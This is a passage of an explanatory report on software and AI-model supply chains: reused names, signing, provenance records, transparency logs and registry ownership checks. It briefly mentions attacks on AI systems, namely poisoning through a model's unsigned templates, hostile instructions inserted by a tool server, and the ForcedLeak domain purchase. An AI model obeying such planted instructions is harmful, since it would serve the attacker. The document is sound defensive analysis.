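Many signing systems identify the publisher by an email address, a domain or a repository name, and any of these can pass to someone else. Suppose OldLab signed its models as models@oldlab.example and then let the domain lapse. The next owner could recreate the address and might then be able to log in as OldLab, get a certificate for the same identity, and sign models that pass the signature check. IBM's signing email address and login service both depend on ibm.com, which IBM is unlikely to lose, but a small research group could easily lose its domain.

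A long-lived key avoids this problem because it doesn't pass to the domain's next owner. NVIDIA, for example, signs the models in its online catalogue, NGC, with its own private key and publishes a certificate for verifying the signatures. But a publisher can lose the key or have it stolen, and an honest successor who never received it can't sign an update that users will accept.

Few publishers have been willing to manage keys. Hugging Face lets them sign their changes with keys they keep themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. PyPI stopped accepting similar signatures in 2023 because few projects used them and many existing ones were impossible to verify. Sigstore made signing easier by replacing the long-lived key with a login, but a login often depends on a name that can change owners.

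Sigstore's log records when each signature was made, which can limit the damage once someone notices that a domain has lapsed. If the team learns that OldLab's domain lapsed in March, it can reject signatures made under that address since then and still accept the earlier ones.

### Permanent account numbers

A platform can avoid relying on reusable names by giving each account a number that it never assigns to anyone else. PyPI uses such numbers in *trusted publishing*, which it introduced in April 2023 (PyPI, 2023). A package's maintainer registers a GitHub repository and one of its *workflows*, the files that define automated builds. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues an identity token that describes it. PyPI checks GitHub's signature on the token, compares the description with what the maintainer registered, and issues an upload credential that expires within 15 minutes. The maintainer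 no longer has to store a long-lived credential that somebody could steal.

When a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, PyPI looks up and stores the permanent number of the GitHub account, and every later token must contain the same number. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains that this protects against a stranger who registers the name of a deleted GitHub account, recreates its repository and tries to publish new versions of the package. The stranger's account has the right name but a different number, so PyPI refuses the upload.

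PyPI doesn't have this protection for GitLab, another site for sharing code. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that PyPI checks only the name of a GitLab user or group. If somebody deletes that user or group and a stranger creates another with the same name, PyPI will accept the stranger's tokens.

Developers also use GitHub's identity tokens to give automated builds access to cloud services, where a company may keep its models and data. The cloud service normally checks a field called the "subject", which by default used to identify the repository only by name. GitHub (2023) added permanent numbers as separate fields, but they protected only customers who set up their cloud service to check them. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would put the numbers into the subject itself:

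- Old format: repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main
- New format: repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789:ref:refs/heads/main

The new format applies to every repository created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026. Older repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in, and the change doesn't cover GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* notes that the standard behind these tokens requires subjects that are never reassigned, which the old format could not guarantee.

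The change should also protect many old cloud permissions. A stranger who recreates a deleted repository now gets tokens in the new format, which won't match a permission that requires the exact old subject. Tokens from a repository recreated before July 15 could still match. The UK Ministry of Justice's guidance page *GitHub Actions OIDC Immutable Subject Claims* reports that Microsoft recommends moving existing permissions to the new format.

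A permanent number identifies an account, not the person who controls it. It would expose a takeover like that of PHPass, where the attacker re-registered a GitHub account name. But the number stays the same if the owner sells the account or an attacker takes it over, as happened with ctx, where the attacker reset the original account's password through its lapsed email domain.

An outside audit described by PyPI (2026) found that when a project moved from one organisation to another, teams at the old organisation could keep full control of it, and the new organisation could not see this on the project's pages. PyPI has fixed the flaw and found no transfer in its records that had left anyone with such access. A similar risk remains when a maintainer leaves a project, because any trusted publisher they set up stays registered until somebody removes it.

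### Who signs and who checks

A signature identifies the signer, while a *provenance record* also describes how the signer made the file. PyPI uses signed statements called *attestations*, which link a package file to the repository, workflow and commit that produced it. It introduced them in November 2024 and refuses any it can't verify at upload (PyPI, 2024). According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool create attestations by default.

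PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation and that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. Those projects are probably about 7% of all projects on PyPI but account for more than 20% of the files uploaded, so active projects are more likely to use trusted publishing. PyPI (2025) also reported that the main registries for JavaScript, Ruby and Rust packages have adopted similar systems.

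The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how well a build process protects its provenance records. Build Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys out of reach of the code it is building. The levels apply to the build process, so a Level 3 build can produce a correct record for harmful source code.

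The main shared format for signing models is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) announced in June 2025. A single signature covers a list of the model's files and their hashes. Publishers can sign with Sigstore, a company certificate or a key of their own. The page for Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), classed that October release as an alpha version.

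NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and the models' pages show a "Signed" badge. Kaggle has prototyped a system that requires less effort from publishers. As OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes it, Kaggle automatically signs each model under the uploader's Kaggle identity and shows visitors whether the signature is valid.

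Automatic signing would probably increase the number of signed models, but each signature would show only which account uploaded the model. If the hub identified accounts by reusable names, a stranger who claimed a deleted name would get valid signatures for it. Hubs that sign this way therefore need permanent account numbers too. A thief might also get a valid signature by uploading with a stolen access token. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens.

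Signatures help users only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found in July that publishers had begun to sign models, but that the systems that download and run them still left the check to their operators. A team can choose a model with a "Signed" badge on a website and then deploy it with a program that never checks the signature.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as a model's weights (its learned numbers), and leaving its templates and settings unsigned. The paper's attack works through the unsigned files. Signing the complete release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely have such signatures.

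The original signature also stops matching when the birdwatching team adapts the model to its own pictures. The team would have to sign the new version itself and record which model it started from. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that existing methods cannot efficiently tie signed records about training data to the models developers derive from it.

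### What public logs reveal

Sigstore's log follows the idea of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Engineers created it after hackers broke into the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the real owner of the domain can find it in a log and report it. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that such logs detect misconduct but don't prevent it.

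The log hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the *root*, depends on all the entries. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that the log contains an entry, its operators supply the neighbouring hash at each level, and the user recomputes the root. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so a proof for a log of a billion entries needs only about 30. If the operators altered an old entry, the root would change, and anyone with a record of the earlier root could detect it.

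A publisher can search the log for signatures that someone else made under its identity. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a tool that alerts package maintainers to every new signature linked to their package. A log entry also helps users confirm that they received the same version of a model as everyone else, rather than one made specifically for them.

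These alerts are less useful after a change of owner, because the person who would recognise a false signature may have left. The owner of ctx had been inactive for years and might never have read an alert. A user or security company could watch the log instead and treat the first signature after a long gap as a warning. The log would also give investigators some of the history that Legit Security found missing on Hugging Face.

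Carlini and colleagues suggested a log for image datasets that would show whether everyone received the same list. It could also help people find and remove incorrect captions and expired addresses over time. They proposed similar transparency for download programs, so that nobody could secretly add a malicious component to some users' copies.

Meiklejohn and colleagues want developers to commit to their training data as well. A developer would publish a short value that fixes the contents of the training set without revealing them. Later, the developer could prove whether a particular picture was in the set without disclosing anything else about the set. If somebody discovered that a lapsed domain had served altered pictures, developers could show whether they had used them. The commitment alone can't prove that the developer trained the model on that set and nothing else. There are methods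 for proving how a developer trained a model, but none is practical for large models yet.

The paper also considers the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are changing too fast and that any solution would add too much overhead. Its timings answer the overhead objection for signatures. The urgency objection is stronger, because the known attackers on Hugging Face mostly used lookalike names and new accounts. They could have signed their models too, and only a user who checked the signer's identity would have noticed anything wrong.

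### The Ultralytics compromise

In December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of ultralytics, a Python package for image-recognition models. The project's developers still held the name and were actively maintaining the project, so this was a compromise rather than a change of owner. The attacker got in by two different routes, which makes the case a useful example of how provenance records can help investigators.

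The first two malicious versions of Ultralytics came from the project's own automated build on GitHub. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that one was available for about 12 hours and the other for one hour. Both had valid provenance records. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that these records and Sigstore's logs ruled out a stolen upload credential, so the malicious code must have been in the source repository or been added during the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had tampered with a cache of files that GitHub reuses between builds.

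Two days later, the attacker published two more versions directly to PyPI, using an old upload credential that nobody had revoked. The credential probably dated from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Investigators could tell that the attacker had changed methods because these versions had no attestations and the source repository showed no matching activity.

The records were therefore more useful to investigators than to users. An installer that required an attestation from the project's usual workflow would have blocked the second pair of versions but accepted the first. PyPI expected such attacks to become less effective once installation tools stored each package's usual source and detected when evidence of it was missing.

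A larger attack in May 2026 exploited the same weakness as the first round of the Ultralytics attack. SLSA (2026) describes how an attacker tampered with a build cache used by TanStack, a collection of popular JavaScript libraries. When the project's release workflow loaded the cache, the attacker's code took the workflow's identity token and published 84 malicious packages. Their provenance records named the correct repository and workflow. According to StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for automated builds, the records were valid at Build Level 3. That level requires builds to be isolated from one another, but the shared cache let an outsider's build affect an official release.

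### Dishonest signers and live tools

A build system can produce an accurate provenance record for a dishonest developer's code. PyPI's security documentation warns that trusted publishing doesn't guarantee that code is safe or that its authors are trustworthy. The maintainer who sabotaged node-ipc in 2022 could have signed the harmful version with a valid key. If a project sells its signing key along with its name, as might have happened had polyfill.io used one, the buyer can sign whatever it likes. A team needs other evidence to tell whether a project has changed owners and whether the new owner is honest.

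For a live tool, a signature on the server's program doesn't show that the operator is running that program. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs stored model files but not a running model's answers. Sharif proposes signing each answer and tying it to a specific model version.

A similar system could help the birdwatching assistant detect a change of owner. If the forecast server signed every answer with a long-lived key, a stranger who bought only the domain could not produce valid signatures, and the assistant could stop using the server. But the signatures would still be valid if the original operator sent a false forecast or began adding hostile instructions to its answers.

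## Rules for retiring and rechecking names

A signature reveals a change of owner only if the old owner signed and the user checks. A platform can also protect people who do neither, because it decides whether a stranger can take over a name and how often to recheck who owns it. Such rules counter the third premise of the takeover argument, that ownership can change without the pipeline detecting it.

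### Four designs

Suppose OldLab wants to publish Java packages on Maven Central under a namespace based on its domain. It has to add a text record to the domain's DNS settings, which only the domain's holder can do. Maven Central checks for the record once, and OldLab then keeps its permission to publish indefinitely.

A platform can instead give the permission an expiry date, after which the owner has to prove control again. Website certificates work this way. A stricter platform checks the domain every time somebody uses the name. A platform can also refuse to give a name to a second owner. A model hub could do this because it assigns its own account names, but a platform that bases its names on domains can't stop a domain from changing hands.

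The main evidence on these designs comes from Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, who studied Maven Central, website certificates and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS). ENS lets people send cryptocurrency to a readable name, such as an ordinary domain, instead of a long wallet address. Its older method checks the domain once and writes a permanent entry to the Ethereum blockchain. Its newer method checks a signed record in the domain's DNS settings each time the name is used.

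### How many links go stale

Registries don't publish a domain's full history, so the researchers reconstructed ownership periods from three sources. Public registration records gave the current registration's start date. Archived registry lists showed which domains were active each day, and the researchers looked up every linked domain daily. If a domain disappeared for 80 days or more, they treated it as deleted, because a lapsed generic domain takes about that long to pass through the renewal and redemption stages. They counted a link as stale if it remained after its ownership period ended.

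| System | When it checks the domain | Links studied | Stale links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS, older method | Once | 1,882 | About 24% |
| Maven Central | Once | 31,853 | 15.2% |
| Certificates for new domains | At issue, with an expiry date | 52.2 million | About 2.7% |
| ENS, newer method | On every use | No complete count | None by design |

The paper gives two counts of stale links for ENS's older method, 425 and 456, which would be 23% and 24% of the total.

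The method can't detect a sale, because a sold domain keeps its registration date. It can also miss a domain that someone re-registers immediately, if no registration record shows the new date. The researchers preferred to undercount, so the true shares are probably higher. But an owner who lets a domain lapse for months and then re-registers it would look like a new owner.

The figures don't isolate the effect of the design. Maven Central has accumulated links for about 20 years and ENS for seven, while the certificate data cover only six months, too short for a new domain to reach its first annual renewal. But new domains are unusually short-lived, so the researchers think 2.7% is probably higher than the rate for all website certificates.

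The two ENS methods make a fairer comparison, since they do the same job for similar users. Since late 2025, more than 10,000 links made with the newer method have stopped working because the record behind them disappeared. All of them would have stayed valid under the older method. No new domain owner has replaced a stale link of the older kind, and the median age of those stale links is 1.9 years. But the newer method may have broken some legitimate links, since owners who still hold their domains could have deleted the record by mistake.

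Nearly all certificates for lapsed domains stayed valid until they expired. The authorities that issue certificates can cancel them early, but they did so for only 4.3% of these 675,000 stale certificates. The share was 11.6% for domains that somebody had since re-registered. The median stale certificate lasted 75 days, because most had a 90-day term. Industry rules will limit terms to 47 days by 2029, which should roughly halve that time.

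A domain's former owner can use a stale certificate to impersonate the new owner's site if they can also divert its visitors. Researchers found about 7,300 certificates that servers were still presenting after someone had re-registered the domain.

The researchers' first recommendation is to check a name on every use, but this solves only part of the problem for AI pipelines. Someone sending money to a domain's wallet usually wants to pay the current owner, but someone downloading a picture from a four-year-old dataset wants the file that the former owner published.

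The researchers also recommend protecting what a name points to with something besides the name itself, such as a secret key. Maven Central was the only one of the three systems where controlling a domain could be enough to publish new versions of someone else's packages.

### The 214 Maven namespaces

The researchers looked for signs that anyone had exploited stale links on Maven Central. They could date the start of the problem for 4,053 stale namespaces. In 547 of these, somebody published new package versions after the original ownership period had ended. The domains of 290 of the 547 namespaces had since been re-registered, and 214 of the 290 received new versions after the re-registration.

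An attacker could be behind some of the 214, but there are innocent explanations. The original developers may have let the domain expire and kept publishing from their old account, which Maven Central doesn't require them to revalidate. They may also have re-registered the domain themselves, or passed the project to an honest successor who did. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the packages' contents and signing keys before and after the change. The researchers haven't done this yet, so they describe the namespaces as available for attack and don't report any as attacked.

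Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts associated with expired domains. It also reviews claims to existing namespaces by hand, which makes a takeover harder than the domain rule alone suggests. But researchers found stale namespaces still publishing in 2026, so the cleanup either missed some accounts or didn't continue.

A platform that can't check every link constantly can use domain registration dates to decide which to check first. In both Maven Central and ENS's older method, domains mostly lapsed just after an anniversary of their registration, most often the first. Checking each link once a year, shortly after its domain's renewal date, would therefore catch many stale links with little work. Links made soon after a domain's registration were also more likely to go stale. In Maven Central, the median time between registering the domain and making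 the link was 123 days for links that later went stale and 1,169 days for the others.

These patterns predict which links will break, but a rare lapse in an old, widely used namespace could do more harm than many lapses in new ones. Past behaviour can also mislead. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers for 89 days. It found that choosing which entries to recheck by how much they had changed before missed too many new changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text reviewed and regularly rechecking every entry.

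### PyPI's checks on email domains

After an initial round of checks in April 2025, PyPI began checking the domains in its users' email addresses for signs of expiry, using a status service from Fastly's Domainr. If a domain enters its redemption period, PyPI stops treating the address as verified and won't send password resets to it.

PyPI checks each domain about every 30 days. A stranger normally can't register a lapsed generic domain until 35 days after redemption begins, so one check should fall within that window, with about five days to spare. Country-code domains may follow other timetables, which could make the margin smaller.

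PyPI's check won't detect a domain that changes hands without expiring. PyPI assumes that both parties to such a transfer are cooperating, but a buyer who wants a domain for its website also gets control of its email, and the seller may have forgotten about an old package account. The check could also miss expired domains that registrars sell before the redemption stage, since they might never show the status that PyPI looks for.

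An honest maintainer who renews a domain late may be unable to reset a password, but this is a small problem because a second verified address prevents it. The package stays available, so users' pipelines don't break.

### The MCP Registry

The MCP Registry, the public catalogue of tool servers, checks ownership when somebody publishes. To use a name such as com.example/weather, a publisher creates a key pair and puts the public key in the domain's DNS settings or in a file on its website. At login, the publishing tool signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key on the domain.

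This is stricter than Maven Central's single check. If OldLab's domain lapses, its DNS record disappears and OldLab can't log in to publish another version. But the domain's next owner can add a new key and publish under the same name. If someone buys the domain and keeps the old DNS settings, the seller can still publish until somebody removes the old record, because the registry accepts any valid key it finds on the domain.

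The Model Context Protocol documentation mentions no later check on servers already listed, and the MCP Registry's description of its software states only that the registry validates ownership "when publishing". An early version of the registry's questions and answers described a better system, in which the registry would verify domains again every day, block publishing if a check failed and show warnings on older entries. It would also track GitHub repositories by their permanent ID numbers. None of this appears in the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* as of July 2026, and there is no public sign that the project built it.

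According to the same page, publishers can't currently delete a server from the registry. An honest operator who shuts down a server and gives up its domain therefore can't remove the listing first. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found a similar problem in other MCP registries, where 212 dead links pointed to GitHub accounts that anyone could re-register.

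A daily check would detect an empty domain but could still pass a new owner who had set up a valid key. The registry could compare that key with the previous one and request a manual review if they differ. Honest publishers also replace their keys, so some of these reviews would be false alarms.

### Names that platforms retire

GitHub permanently retires some names when an owner renames or deletes an account, according to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*. If a public repository in the account had more than 100 clones, or more than 100 uses in automated builds, in the previous week, nobody can create another repository with the same account and repository name. Repositories that contain an action listed on GitHub's marketplace get this protection at any level of use. For container images, which are packaged programs ready to run, the threshold is 5,000 downloads.

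Other names can be registered again. A deleted account's name becomes available after 90 days, according to GitHub's *Personal account reference*. Users see errors during those 90 days, which gives them time to find out what happened. GitHub's *Username changes* mentions no such delay after a rename, and users may see no errors because of the redirect.

The one-week measurement leaves gaps. A repository with a steady 90 clones a week would have nearly 4,700 a year and still not qualify. A careful owner who persuades most users to switch to a new address before closing the old account could reduce weekly use below the threshold, which would leave the few pipelines that never switched unprotected.

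GitHub retires only the combination of account and project name, so a stranger can still register the account OldLab, publish different projects there and benefit from OldLab's reputation. The old owner could prevent this by keeping the account open but empty, but GitHub's username policy prohibits holding account names inactive for future use, and GitHub may remove or rename accounts that do so. An owner who keeps an old name to protect its users could therefore appear to be breaking the rules.

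Retiring a name can also lock out its rightful owner. In *After the acount username changed*, XuHandsome describes renaming one account and giving its old name to another account they also owned. GitHub refused to let the second account recreate a repository because the repository's full name had been retired. If somebody already holds an account name, GitHub considers only trademark complaints as grounds for releasing it.

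GitLab is more willing to give idle names to people who request them. Under its *Name Squatting Policy*, support staff contact the holder of a requested name and, if the request succeeds, free the name by adding "_idle" to the old account's name. The holder has to reply and ask to keep the name; logging in isn't enough. This is fair to a newcomer if the account was never used. But if other systems still trust the account, GitLab's own staff may give the trusted name to a new owner. PyPI's trusted publishing, for example, identifies GitLab accounts only by name.

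Hugging Face's rules are harder to establish. Its page on moving repositories has no rule on who may use the old name afterwards, and the company doesn't appear to have published a threshold like GitHub's for automatically retiring popular names. In *How to change your username*, a forum volunteer trying to help with an organisation's name found only scattered clues to the rules. An owner planning to close an account therefore can't easily find out whether its users will be safe.

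A service can permanently bar other accounts from reusing a name. mctx, a small service that hosts MCP servers, gives each server a web address that includes a name chosen by its developer. Under mctx's *Slug Reservation & Cooling-Off Period*, if the developer deletes the server, only the same account can use the name again, after a seven-day wait. Developers also can't transfer names to anyone else. This protects agents that still have the old address, but it also prevents an honest handover of a project. The addresses remain safe only while mctx keeps its own domain.

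For a model hub, the case for banning name reuse is strong. If a deleted model's name stays empty, a pipeline that requests it fails, and the developer has to choose a replacement deliberately. A ban mainly inconveniences newcomers who want a short or familiar account name, and they can choose another. A hub could reduce that inconvenience by letting someone reuse an account name but permanently retiring every model path the previous owner published under it. GitHub already does this for its popular repositories.

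### Google's daily scan

A catalogue can protect its customers even if the original hub allows names to be reused. According to Unit 42, Google scans its Vertex AI catalogue daily and marks a model "verification unsuccessful" if its Hugging Face author no longer exists, which prevents customers from deploying it.

The scan should work well if an account name stays unclaimed for at least a day. If a stranger registers the name within hours of its deletion, the next scan may find that the author exists and miss the change. Unit 42 doesn't report whether Google also checks that it is still the same account. Comparing permanent account numbers would reveal the change, if Hugging Face made them available. Until then, Google could store its own copy of each model it has verified, provided it had the storage space and the licence allowed it.

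The protection ends at the catalogue. Someone who downloads the same model directly from Hugging Face gets no warning from Google's scan.

### Checks on the user's side

Website owners can also monitor the names they depend on without waiting for a platform to act. Hashes rarely help them because scripts change so often. In *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, Ferdman and Nikiforakis (2025) cite an earlier study in which the content of only 3% of web scripts stayed the same. They built a system called LiMS that instead checks properties such as the age of a domain or the other sites a script contacts.

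LiMS installs a small program in the browser of anyone who visits a protected website. The program intercepts each request from the site's pages and checks with the website's server whether the requested address meets the owner's policies. The server normally returns a stored result, while another component tests the policies separately. If an address fails any policy, the browser gets a "not found" response and the website's owner gets a report.

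One policy blocks every domain registered after a date set by the website's owner. If a supplier's domain lapses and a stranger registers it, the new registration date falls after the cutoff, so the browser never contacts the stranger's server. This could have stopped a 2022 campaign in which attackers re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading its script, and the attackers used it to steal card details.

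The policy would be impractical if websites often linked to new domains. The researchers examined saved home pages from 85 sites over about a year, and 45 of the sites never added a domain younger than the youngest one already there. Most of the others did so only occasionally, usually for a new service or a temporary event, and their owners could have approved these domains by hand. The main exception was kottke.org, a blog that constantly links to different websites.

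This test shows that the policy would cause few false alarms on such sites, but it didn't measure how many attacks the policy would stop. The sample included only sites that Common Crawl saved in all ten snapshots, and only the links visible in their home pages. In a separate speed test on 394 sites, the full system added 250 to 400 milliseconds to the median first visit and almost nothing to later ones.

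The policy wouldn't have caught the 2024 sale of polyfill.io, because the domain kept its original registration date. Another LiMS policy, which reports scripts that start contacting unfamiliar sites, might have caught it. If the browser can't reach the LiMS server after several attempts, it allows all requests, which keeps the website working but removes the protection.

LiMS was designed for web pages, but its date rule would also suit AI systems that use fixed lists of names. If Salesforce had rejected any domain registered after Salesforce approved it, it would probably have blocked the one that Noma bought for ForcedLeak. The rule would work much less well for an agent that searches the open web, because useful new sites appear every day, as they do on kottke.org.

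A dataset download program could skip pictures whose domains were registered after the dataset's release. Unlike a strict hash check, this would keep pictures that the original websites have harmlessly altered. It would require one lookup per domain, or about 5.6 million for LAION-400M. That seems feasible, since Thottungal Valapu and colleagues have collected registration records for 113 million domains. But some national registries, including Germany's, don't provide the registration date, and a domain that was sold would still pass because a sale doesn't change that date. Nobody seems to have tested the rule on an image dataset.

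### Waiting before an update

Users can also follow PyPI's advice to wait a few days before installing a new package version, without needing to know who owns the name. The wait starts again with each release. In the pingdomv3 case, a three-day wait would have let through the new owner's harmless first version but stopped the malicious one, which JFrog detected on the day it appeared.

Security companies scan new packages without waiting for customers to install them, so they can still discover attacks even if everyone else waits.

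A wait long enough to catch a takeover like that of ctx would delay many security fixes, but registries could help installers apply longer waits only where they are most useful. A registry could flag releases from accounts that had been silent for years, as in the node-ipc attack, so that installers hold them for several weeks while accepting updates from active maintainers after a few days. Honest maintainers returning after a long absence would also have to wait, so the registry would need a way to speed up urgent security fixes.

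Waiting before installing is less useful for models. A scanner may find malicious code in a model file within hours, but it can't easily detect that a stranger's bird model now confuses two species of heron. If nobody tests for that error during the wait, it will still be there when the team installs the model.
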